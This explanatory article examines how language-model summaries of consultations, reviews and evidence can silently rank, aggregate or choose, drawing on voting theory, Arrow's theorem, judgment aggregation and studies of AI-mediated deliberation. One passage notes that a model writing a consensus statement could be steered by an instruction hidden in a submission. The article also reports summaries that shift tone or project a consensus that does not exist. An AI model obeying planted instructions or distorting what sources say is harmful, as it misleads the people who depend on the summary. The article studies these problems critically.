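# Can a language model that only summarises be trusted to rank, aggregate or choose?

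## What is the difference between summarising and deciding?

Automatic summarisation uses software to turn one or more texts into a shorter one. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as condensing an input while keeping its salient information. The software is now usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. People use it to condense product reviews, consultation responses, case files and trial results. In the strict sense, a summary is meant to report only what is in its sources, but models often add a phrase about which option leads or what most people think.

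Suppose a town library asks its users about three options: opening on Sundays (A), staying open until eight on weekdays (B), or keeping the current hours and spending the money on books (C). Six people reply.

1. "B. I finish work at six and never get there in time."
2. "B, though I'd be happy with A as well."
3. "A. Sunday is the only day I can bring the children. Evenings are no use to us."
4. "C. Half the shelves are empty."
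5. "Either A or B, as long as something changes."
6. "B, but not if the staff have to do it without extra pay."

One summary might read: "Three people put late opening first; one of them would also welcome Sundays, and another makes extra pay for staff a condition. One asked for Sundays and has no use for evenings. One would accept either. One wanted the money spent on books." A second summary adds a fifth sentence to these four: "Overall, B is preferred."

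None of the six people wrote that fifth sentence or anything equivalent to it. Writing it requires deciding whether reply 6 is a vote for B, what to do with reply 5, whether a parent who cannot use evenings counts the same as a person mildly in favour of them, and whether three out of six is enough for "overall". If we leave out the conditional reply and count everyone who would accept an option, A and B tie at three each. B may still be the right answer, but choosing it requires a rule, and different rules can give different winners from the same replies.

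### How a model writes the fifth sentence

A person who wrote "overall, B is preferred" would probably have made a tally first. A language model instead splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. It adds one token to the text, then repeats the calculation. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a context that grows token by token. A mechanism called attention links the new token to the input, using weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The model computes these weights afresh as it goes, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. So once it has written "Overall," the next word depends on all six replies and on the four sentences already written. The procedure doesn't require the model to work out three, one and one,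 store those numbers where a user could see them, and base the sentence on them.

A model that miscounts a list can still contain the correct count. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and inspect, how many items were in a bracketed list of three to fifteen. On lists of common English words, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 89% depending on the model. In one comparison, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 counted ten-item lists correctly every time but eleven-item lists only 5% of the time. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical readout, on the models' internal activity. When the written answer was wrong, the probe still recovered the true number 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a control with shuffled labels.

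Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found the same split in smaller models. When Llama-3.2-1B is shown the word "apple" ten times, it answers eight, although a probe can read the right number almost perfectly from every layer after the first. Venkatesh traced the error to one late block that overwrites the count, and disabling that block changed the wrong answer. A model can therefore represent the right number internally while the reader sees only the wrong one in its output.

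Models that write out their reasoning before answering are a partial exception. Shan and colleagues scattered records through a long passage and asked for the total. Without written reasoning, median accuracy across twelve groups of models fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and zero with twenty, even in short passages. With reasoning switched on, the models listed the records one after another, and average accuracy rose by 28 to 63 percentage points. The written list serves as a tally, but a fallible one. If the model misses each record with probability γ, the chance of a correct total for N records is roughly (1 − γ)^N, so a 2% miss rate would leave about a third of twenty-record totals wrong.

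These are mostly small models, so we can't assume their error rates apply to the strongest systems of late 2026. But even in those systems, a statement like "overall, B is preferred" is not based on a stored result unless the system runs a program that counts or writes out a tally that someone can check.

### From extraction to choice

A summary can involve five operations, and a single sentence may combine several of them. The table orders them from those whose results a reader can check against one source to those that depend on a rule no source states.

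| Operation | Definition | In the library's case | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Turning each source into a structured record of its content, one source at a time | Person 3 wants Sundays and has no use for evenings | Reply 3 |
| Content selection | Deciding which points from the sources enter the summary | The pay condition stays in, the empty shelves drop out | All six replies and a view of what matters |
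| Aggregation | Combining many inputs into one collective statement, such as a count, an average or a verdict | Three of six put B first | All six replies and a rule for what counts |
| Ranking | Putting options in an order of merit, priority or support | B, then A, then C | The same, plus a measure of support |
| Choice | Naming one option as the one to take, or dropping the others | The library should open late | All of the above, plus what the library wants and can afford |

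An aggregation rule is an explicit procedure that turns individual inputs into a collective result, such as a majority vote or a weighted mean. A ranking, aggregation or choice that appears in generated text without a stated rule is an implicit decision. Some aggregations, such as a plain count, are close to extraction because anyone can quickly repeat them, while others, such as the verdict "users want longer hours", are close to choice.

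Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, draw a similar distinction between deciding what the collective stance is and deciding how to express it. They call the second job realisation, which means putting an already computed result into words without altering it. In ordinary one-prompt summarisation the model does both at once. They argue that when the sources conflict, this usually produces a text that projects "a consensus that does not exist". Two strong models, GPT-5 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, produced reasonable summaries of conflicting film reviews while aggregating as they wrote, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse with the same set-up.

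There is some evidence that models also make more factual mistakes in the lower rows of the table. Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and checked individual claims against outside sources. The human summaries were more reliable, particularly on claims that needed reasoning or synthesis. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

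Content selection is the difficult row, because a reader may be able to check each sentence in a summary, but no single source can show whether the summary kept the right ones. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, measured what models keep by asking for summaries of 200 words, then 100, and so on down to 10, and recording which questions about the document a reader could still answer. They also asked 18 people with training in the relevant fields to rate how important each type of question was. Agreement between raters was fairly good for meeting transcripts (an average correlation of 0.60) and poor for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers (0.16). Rating types of question is different from writing a summary, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much human summaries would differ, but people who know a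 field evidently disagree about what matters in it.

Asking the model what it considers important does not help much either. In the same experiments, which used models from 2024, the correlation between the models' importance ratings and what they kept in their summaries was at most 0.56. The selection also depends on the prompt. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) reports that assigning the model a different role changed the content of its summaries of a legal case and how favourable they seemed to each side.

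### The two-readers test

As a working test, a sentence in a summary contains a decision if two careful readers of the same sources could disagree about it without either of them having misread anything.

"Person 4 wanted the money spent on books" passes the test, because anyone who denies it has misread reply 4. "Overall, B is preferred" fails, because two people can read every reply correctly and still disagree about it. One counts first choices and agrees, while the other discounts the conditional reply, counts acceptable options and calls it a tie. The test also reveals a small decision in extraction, since two people might reasonably differ over whether reply 6 supports B. Quoting the condition in that reply removes the decision.

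Deciding whether to write "most respondents" is often little more than arithmetic, and the usual dispute is over which respondents to count. Three of the six library users put B first, which is half, but only five named a single first choice, and three of five is most. Giving the numbers settles the dispute, and the reader then doesn't need the word "most".

"The main concern" is harder to repair because it could mean the concern raised most often, the one people felt most strongly about, or the one with the worst consequences if ignored. A reader is likely to assume frequency, but the models that Trienes and colleagues studied do not reliably select information by how often it appears. Only 26% of the clinical-trial abstracts in their sample covered adverse effects, yet the summaries of those abstracts regularly included that information. Including it may be good judgment, but it is still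 a judgment, and "the concern that most people raised" would have a different answer.

Calling the evidence "mixed" is a verdict, though people often use the word to avoid deciding. Suppose eight trials of a treatment find a benefit and two small ones find none. Two readers can agree on every number, yet one calls the evidence mixed and the other calls it mostly positive. The first reader has judged that the contrary results are strong enough to block a conclusion. This differs from abstention, which means returning no verdict when the inputs do not support one. The sentence "Eight trials found a benefit and two did not; the two were small" leaves the verdict open.

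A bulleted list can fail the test as a whole even if every line passes, because it can alter a reader's conclusion without containing an error or a ranking. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a financial document has "no single correct summary". In the study, a model condensed the management-discussion sections of 300 quarterly company filings into a fixed number of bullets. Two other models then read either the full section or the bullets and judged whether the outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish. The judgment differed between the two versions in 31.5% of cases. It changed in 7.0% of cases when the same models reread the full text, so most of the difference comes from the condensing. The readers were models, and human analysts might react less, or more.

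The omitted outlier is the extreme case, because the summary has no sentence about it to test. "Library users want longer hours, on Sundays or in the evening" is a fair account of five replies out of six, but it leaves out option C, and dropping an option is one of the two ways of making a choice. The test therefore has to be whether two careful readers could disagree about including reply 4. They could, as they could about almost anything a summary leaves out, so a test applied this strictly finds a decision in every summary.

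### Can any summary of evidence avoid deciding?

Philosophers of science have argued over a version of this problem since the 1950s. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, claimed that value judgments are part of scientific method itself. He thought the usual arguments for this were too weak. For instance, choosing a research problem involves values, but a critic can answer that the choice comes before the science starts. Rudner argued instead that scientists accept and reject hypotheses even though evidence never completely verifies them, so whoever accepts one has decided that the evidence is "strong enough". How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We demand much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

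Decision theory gives a threshold for accepting a hypothesis. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *a* the loss from accepting it when it is false, and *r* the loss from rejecting it when it is true. Accepting has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*a* < *pr*, or equivalently when *p* > *a*/(*a* + *r*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false acceptance is 99 times worse, the threshold is 0.99. A summary of drug trials that says "the evidence shows that the drug is safe" implies that the evidence met some threshold of this kind, but when a model generates the summary, nobody may have chosen that threshold.

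Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment but drew the opposite conclusion, that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine. How strong the evidence must be that the batch is free of live virus depends on what the vaccine is for, which the hypothesis does not specify. A physician wants it for children and a veterinarian wants it for pet monkeys. Suppose the probability that the batch is clean is 0.98, and the veterinarian requires at least 0.9 but the physician requires 0.999. Any single verdict, "clean" or "not shown to be clean", is wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone does not help, because it gives the wrong answer to everyone with less at stake. The scientist should therefore report 0.98 and let each of them decide.

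This is close to what people hope for from a summarising model. Rudner, however, had anticipated the reply. He wrote that to state that the probability is 0.98 is to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.98, which requires a judgment about sufficient evidence, as accepting any hypothesis does. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than hypotheses about vaccines. This answer is not very satisfying, because it leaves unclear what scientists are doing when they report a probability. Jeffrey seems to have felt this, since he listed the objection among the weightiest against his view and conceded that the difficulties "may be fatal" to it, though he insisted that they could not rescue Rudner's view either.

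The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, adds the extra layer in its reports by attaching confidence levels to its probability statements. Dethier (2023) cites the panel's high confidence that equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The panel uses "likely" to state the probability and "high confidence" to vouch for it.

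The later literature has not returned to Jeffrey's clean division of labour. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed but defends his conclusion with a repaired argument, based partly on the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. A talk at the July 2026 conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy (AAP) argued that advisers also help determine which actions and outcomes are considered, before anyone assigns probabilities. This is another case of content selection, and reporting probabilities does not remove it.

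Rudner seems right that some deciding is unavoidable, but his regress does not show that the amount is always the same. "Three of six put B first" rests on accepting that reply 6 counts, and a reader who disagrees can look at reply 6 and change the three to a two. A reader given only "Overall, B is preferred" can't make that correction. Jeffrey's argument also survives in a weaker form: a writer who does not know what is at stake for the readers should leave them the judgments that depend on it. This is compatible with Rudner's own remedy, which was for scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make, because judgments made unconsciously leave part of the method "scientifically out of control".

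The difference between summarising and deciding is a matter of degree, but it is clear enough to work with. A sentence counts as summary if readers can settle any dispute about it by checking the sources and, where it gives a number, the counting rule printed beside it. It counts as a decision if settling the dispute requires knowing what somebody wants or how much a mistake would harm them. Selecting what to include always involves some deciding, and the practical response is to state what the selection was for and keep the full sources within reach. In the library's case, the summary can go as far as "three of six put late opening first, one of them on condition that staff get extra pay". Going further requires a rule, which the library should supply.

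## Why can the same inputs support several rankings?

A library that wants to supply a rule must first choose one, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose the town plans a new library building and asks nine people to rank three possible sites, A, B and C. Four people answer A, B, C, three answer B, C, A, and two answer C, B, A. Everyone ranks every site without conditions, so there is nothing to misread, but three ordinary rules still give three different orders.

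| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices: count how often each site comes first | 4 | 3 | 2 | A, B, C |
| Borda count: 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second, 0 for a last | 8 | 12 | 7 | B, A, C |
| Head-to-head majorities: compare the sites in pairs | Loses to B and to C, 4 to 5 each time | Beats A 5 to 4 and C 7 to 2 | Beats A 5 to 4, loses to B 2 to 7 | B, C, A |

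Anyone with the nine answers can check the statement that site A drew the most first choices. Calling A "the preferred site" assumes, without saying so, that the site with the most first choices should win. Under head-to-head majorities A comes last, because five of the nine people prefer both other sites to it.

Much of the disagreement depends on how much a second place is worth. Suppose a first place earns 1 point, a last place 0, and a second place *s* points, where *s* is between 0 and 1. The totals are then 4 for A, 3 + 6*s* for B and 2 + 3*s* for C. A leads if *s* is below 1/6, B leads if it is above, and C overtakes A once *s* passes 2/3. The town has to choose *s*, because the nine rankings don't determine it. But B finishes ahead of C at every value of *s* and also beats C head to head, so a summary can put B above C without favouring any of these rules.

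Examples in which voting rules disagree are easy to construct, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. With real ballots, the rules often agree on the winner and differ only lower down, although first-choice counting can be an exception. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether the rules agree on the winner in their case.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can have all of a short list of attractive properties. With at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no rule meets all five of the following conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out.

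- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
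- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever the others want.

According to the equivalent statement in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026), a procedure that always yields a ranking and satisfies the domain, unanimity and independence conditions must have a dictator.

Small changes to the nine answers show where each rule fails. If the two people who answered C, B, A had answered C, A, B instead, A would beat B by 6 to 3, B would beat C by 7 to 2, and C would beat A by 5 to 4. Head-to-head majorities then form a cycle with no top option, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. First-choice counting fails on independence. If the same two people switch from C, B, A to B, A, C, A's 4 to 3 lead over B becomes a 5 to 4 lead for B, although nobody has changed their mind between A and B. The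 Borda count has the same defect. If the three people who answered B, C, A switch to C, B, A, C overtakes A by 10 points to 8, although everyone still orders A and C as before.

A better language model can't avoid this problem. If a model always returns the same ranking for the same answers, it is a procedure of the kind Arrow studied, and it breaks at least one of the conditions. If its ranking varies from run to run, its users have no procedure. The town at least knows which condition it is giving up when it uses a named rule.

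The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every possible set of answers. The answers a town receives may still be easy to combine, so not every collective ranking is arbitrary. Suppose the three sites lie along one road in the order A, B, C, and everyone prefers a site closer to home. With an odd number of voters who each have a strict ranking, head-to-head majorities can't then form a cycle. The original nine answers fit this pattern, which is a fair argument for B. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) relies on the same kind of exception to rank AI models by several performance measures, treating each measure as a voter. A summary that ranks three phones by price, battery and camera has the same problem, even though nobody has voted.

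Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to a sentence like "four of nine put A first", because it doesn't rank the options. The theorem assumes that people supply only rankings. Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Letting people grade the options is one way to avoid the impossibility result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but then someone has to decide how to combine the grades. Arrow called his conditions value judgments and accepted that a procedure need not always satisfy all of them. In his framework, people look for the procedure before they know anyone's preferences. When a model reads the replies and then writes "overall", nobody can tell whether the replies influenced the rule it used.

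### When the majority contradicts itself

Judgments, like rankings, can combine badly. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes a theory that extends Arrow's kind of question from preferences to all judgments, including findings of fact. In its standard example, three judges have to decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law makes the defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

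| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A summary of the three opinions might read: "Most of the judges found that there was a valid contract. Most found that the defendant broke it. The court therefore considered the defendant liable." The first two sentences are correct, but two of the three judges found the defendant not liable, even though the third sentence seems to follow from the first two.

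The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager called this the doctrinal paradox, and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed it into the discursive dilemma. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, argues that these are two separate problems. In the doctrinal paradox, a court must choose between voting on the premises and voting on the outcome. The discursive dilemma is the wider problem that a group can hold majority views that cannot all be true. Christian List and Pettit turned this dilemma into an impossibility theorem of its own, so no way of counting votes removes the difficulty in general.

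Writers can make the same mistake when summarising consultations. Suppose 60% of respondents say that a road is dangerous and 60% say that speed cameras make roads safer. As few as 20% may hold both views, so these figures don't show that most people see a case for cameras on this road. Two majorities guarantee a majority for the combination only if their shares add up to more than 150%, and the judges' shares add up to only 133%. A careful writer would count how many people hold both views and what people said about the conclusion itself.

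### What free text leaves out

The nine people and the three judges answered every question they were asked, but people who write comments usually do not. Even on a generous reading, only two of the six replies about opening hours place all three options. These are replies 2 and 5, which accept both late opening and Sundays. Each of the other four leaves two options unordered. Ignoring ties, each of those four replies can be completed in two ways, so the set can be completed in sixteen ways.

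These gaps don't always matter. If the library counts reply 6, which made extra staff pay a condition, late opening beats both alternatives head to head in all sixteen completions. If the library sets reply 6 aside, late opening either beats Sundays 3 to 1 or ties 2 to 2, depending on which person 4 prefers. Person 4 wrote only that half the shelves are empty. To write "B is preferred" on that basis, a model has to supply an opinion about opening hours for person 4, and a reader can't tell from the sentence that it did.

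Comments also differ in intensity, and a reader may reasonably want to give more weight to the parent who can only come on Sundays. But writing more forcefully doesn't always mean caring more, and a rule that rewards strong language encourages everyone to use it. Counting first choices ignores intensity, while a model writing freely may give it any weight.

It also matters who wrote in. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers. They add that open comment periods attract large volumes of near-duplicate text. No method of counting can recover the views of people who did not reply. A summary can be limited to "the six people who replied", but "library users want longer hours" is also a claim about everyone else, so it needs a sample or some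 other argument to support it.

### The case against letting the model decide

These silent steps matter most in public consultations and votes, because the people who lose have to live with the outcome. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews projects that use language models to summarise submissions, aggregate opinions, stand in for voters or moderate discussion. Lazar and Manuali argue that a summary groups similar views and "at the limit" becomes a decision procedure that converts many inputs into one output.

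Lazar and Manuali argue mainly that, because democracies contain people with opposed interests and values, a decision procedure has to give those who lose a reason to accept defeat. A majority vote does this fairly well, since everyone can see how it works and check the result. The formal rules of social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, also do it, because anyone can apply them again to the same preferences. When a model writes a consensus statement, nobody can inspect or reliably reproduce the step from the opinions to the statement, or rule out that the model was biased or steered by an instruction hidden in a submission. Lazar and Manuali conclude that procedures for reconciling competing interests must be "fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable", and that language models do not meet these criteria and arguably never will.

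They also doubt that new compromise wordings are what politics needs. Participants may approve a generated statement because it is vague, or because the topic barely affects them.

Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about summarising consultation responses, provided the summaries are not skewed or made up and do not leave out too much. But they want to hold models to a higher standard than civil servants, because officials can be held responsible for mistakes and the biases of many officials partly cancel out, while one model can repeat the same bias across thousands of consultations.

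The argument about losers seems right for a summary written from a single prompt, but it is much weaker for a published count, because losers can check it. Some systems fall between the two, with a model doing part of the work and a formal rule doing the rest.

### Pairing a model with a voting rule

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) divide the work this way to represent a large number of written opinions with a short slate of statements. The model predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and writes statements that a given group would rate highly. An explicit algorithm uses these outputs to choose the slate. With 100 people and five statements, it looks for a statement whose twentieth-highest rating is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, then repeats the process with the other 80.

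If the model did both jobs perfectly, the slate would provably satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. Each statement represents an equal share of the people, here 20. No group of 20 or more would then all rate the same alternative statement at or above some level while all rating their assigned statements below it. The guarantee covers every possible statement, including ones nobody has proposed.

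The researchers tested the method for a revised version of the paper in August 2024. They collected the views of 100 US residents on abortion, used GPT-4o to produce five statements, and asked a fresh sample of 100 people to rate them. They then matched 20 people to each statement to maximise the ratings. With this matching, 84 of the 100 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". In the baseline, where GPT-4o wrote five statements directly from the same responses, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings.

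The one-step method did almost as well as the algorithm on average. The algorithm had a clearer advantage when the researchers looked for groups with a shared complaint. Using statements from the rival slate, they could find at most five people with a joint objection to the algorithm's slate, and at most nine with one to the one-step slate. A group of 20 would have violated the condition. The algorithm's main benefit is that, unlike the one-step method, it comes with a stated standard that its output can fail.

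That standard is only as good as the model's predictions. On a seven-point scale, they were wrong by 0.93 points on average and put pairs of differing ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. GPT-4o was also poor at working out which people could agree with one another, so the researchers gave part of that job to a clustering algorithm. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), identifies the same two challenges of writing consensus statements and predicting how people would respond to them.

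Lazar and Manuali object that generative social choice involves no explicit aggregation algorithm, and that 16% of people saw a significant divergence between the statements and the inputs behind them. Neither criticism is quite fair. The algorithm is explicit, although how the model writes statements and predicts ratings is opaque. Of the 16 people, 15 still rated their statement "well" or "very well", and none had supplied the original opinions. The underlying worry remains, because a loser could still blame a bad prediction. For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote on the generated slate alongside statements they wrote themselves, and that the organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation.

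The Habermas Machine (Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Science*, 2024) selects a single statement instead of a slate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a simulated election. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafts many candidate statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head majorities, then picks a winner. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares the strength of the chains of majorities that link the options. In the example with nine people and three sites, the Schulze method would choose B.

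The participants themselves also vote. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system runs the simulated election several times, with 16 candidates in each, and the group ranks four of the winning statements. The members then criticise the statement they chose, and the system produces a revised set for another vote.

People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers removed parts of the system and found that the simulated election contributed most to the high ratings. This supports pairing a model with a rule, although the groups had no more than five members. Tessler and colleagues warn that statements for much larger groups might be short and bland, and that it is hard to check whether a text accurately combines 1,000 opinions.

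They also accept part of Lazar and Manuali's case. The fairness of the vote depends on the predicted rankings, which may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. A larger model would not necessarily fix this, since in the 2024 experiments a fairly small model trained on participants' actual rankings predicted preferences better than a large general-purpose one.

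Even with perfect predictions, someone must choose the voting rule. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion, and that the revised statements gave minorities extra weight. Chooi and colleagues reply that this is an average over many groups and guarantees nothing to any particular minority. The Schulze method can override a large minority in favour of a slim majority. Chooi and colleagues propose a rule that gives every group veto power in proportion to its size. Under this rule, a coalition with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set makes up more than 70% of the options.

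This rule also leaves only B for the nine people and three sites. The five people who rank A last can block it because they prefer two-thirds of the options to it, and a group of five needs to prefer more than four-ninths. The four who rank C last can block it because they also prefer two-thirds of the options to it, and a group of four needs to prefer more than five-ninths. No group is large enough to block B.

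In simulations with preferences that ChatGPT generated, Chooi and colleagues found that the Schulze method and first-choice counting could select statements that fell well short of their standard. Asking a language model to write a common-ground statement often worked well, but the results were significantly worse when the model was not properly tuned to the population. They also proved that finding a good statement is easier than recognising it. If ε is the permitted shortfall from the standard, the number of samples needed to include a good statement grows roughly as 1/ε, while the number needed to identify one grows roughly as 1/ε². A model's ability to write an acceptable compromise therefore doesn't show that it can identify which of its drafts is acceptable.

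Some critics reject consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as understood by Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after. It also discusses Palomo Hernández's argument that the training data, the target and the aggregation method each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Naming the voting rule makes part of that view public without making it neutral.

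Designers also disagree about how much of the process people should carry out themselves. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining bottleneck, since participants must still read, write and return as a discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. Enríquez and colleagues agree with Lazar and Manuali that language models should be kept at a distance from formal decisions.

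The same technology could be used more modestly. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and asking further questions where the predictions are uncertain. For the library, this would mean asking person 4, who wrote only about the shelves, whether they would prefer late opening or Sunday opening.

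## How can a summary favour one option without ranking anything?

Even if the library published its voting rule and banned the word "overall", a summary might still push readers towards one option. Suppose a member of staff writes a short paper comparing late opening with Sunday opening, and a model summarises it. The table shows six changes the model could make that would favour late opening without adding a ranking, a total or a recommendation.

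| Mechanism | Before (the staff paper) | After (the summary) |
|---|---|---|
| Content selection | Sunday opening would suit families, but no buses run that day. Late opening would suit commuters, but the car park closes at six. | Sunday opening would suit families, but no buses run that day. Late opening would suit commuters. |
| Order of mention | Late opening would be popular but costly. | Late opening would be costly but popular. |
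| Unequal space | Late opening would help commuters and students. Sunday opening would help families and shift workers. | Late opening would help commuters and students, while Sunday opening would help others. |
| Changed quantifier | Some staff are willing to work evenings. | Many staff are willing to work evenings. |
| Dropped hedge or condition | Late opening may bring in more visitors if the buses run until nine. | Late opening will bring in more visitors. |
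| Shifted tone | Staff raised questions about Sunday opening. | Staff voiced alarm about Sunday opening. |

A summary can favour one option through what it includes, the order it uses and the space it gives each option, even if every sentence is true. Checking each sentence would therefore not reveal that the summary leaves out the car park. Leaving out both drawbacks would not necessarily be fairer. If the missing buses rule out half the library's users and the car park is a minor nuisance, a summary that mentions neither favours Sundays, because it omits the more serious drawback.

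Order matters within a sentence because readers usually give more weight to whatever follows "but". It also matters in a list, where readers see the top option first and perhaps read it most carefully. A summary can also give options unequal space because its source does. If the staff paper has two pages on late opening because the staffing rules are complicated, a summary that keeps the same proportions will use most of its words on late opening too, even though complicated staffing rules are no reason to prefer it.

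Changed quantifiers and dropped conditions are easier to catch than changes in tone, because they alter the claim itself. Three people could be "some staff" but not "many staff". The bus condition might be the most important fact in the paper if the library would have to pay for the buses. "Alarm" is clearly too strong for "questions", but careful readers might disagree about whether "concerns" would be accurate.

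### Why readers treat emphasis as information

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than their words literally mean. He argued that we treat conversation as cooperative and expect speakers to follow four maxims. They should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners look for an unstated meaning that would explain it. Grice called this unstated meaning an implicature.

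Grice's best-known example is a reference for a student applying for a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, because the teacher must know more than this and would have mentioned anything better.

Readers of the library's summary can reason in the same way. The summary gives a drawback for Sunday opening and none for late opening, so they assume that late opening has no comparable drawback. They also expect a writer to put important points early and not waste space on trivia, so they take position and length as signs of importance, even if the model put late opening first only because the staff paper did.

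It can be reasonable to read a summary's emphasis as a sign of which option is better. Decision theorists hold that a rational choice shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent descriptions a person sees, but experiments on framing have repeatedly shown that people's choices do. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that this is partly because a speaker's choice of description usually carries information. For instance, people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it was full earlier. A model learned to write from people with such habits, so its emphasis will sometimes be informative too, but a reader can't tell informative emphasis from an accident of the input.

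Grice also pointed out that speakers can cancel an implicature. Adding "the options are in alphabetical order" cancels anything the order might imply. Adding "both options have drawbacks not listed here" cancels the suggestion that an option has no drawbacks beyond those listed, although readers still don't learn what the others are.

### How often do models change the tone?

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues had six models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from CNN and the US broadcaster NPR. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 26.42% of cases on average.

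One customer reviewing a Samsung tablet liked its price, speed, weight and looks, and wrote "I still really enjoy it most of the time", but was returning it because of the storage, the battery and other faults. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept most of the complaints but only two points of praise, the customisation and the choice of apps. The label changed from neutral to negative. This is content selection of the kind in the table, though it's debatable whether it made the summary less accurate, since the customer was returning the tablet.

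The earliest version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025) covered only four of the six models, and the average change was 21.86%. Alessa and colleagues added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, in response to peer reviewers, and both did worse than most of the original four. The new models' summaries changed the label of 27.8% and 26.5% of the reviews, respectively, and of 45.9% and 41.9% of the interviews. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, but the problem was not obviously fading as models improved.

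These rates depend on the labels being right. In the researchers' check, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of 500 reviews matched the customers' own star ratings 92% of the time. If mistakes on a review and on its summary were independent, mistakes alone could make up to about 15% of unchanged pairs look changed, which is roughly the rate three of the models showed on reviews (14.5% to 16%). The mistakes probably overlap, since a summary shares much of its wording with the review, so their effect should be smaller. Still, it is hard to know how much of the change at the low end is real.

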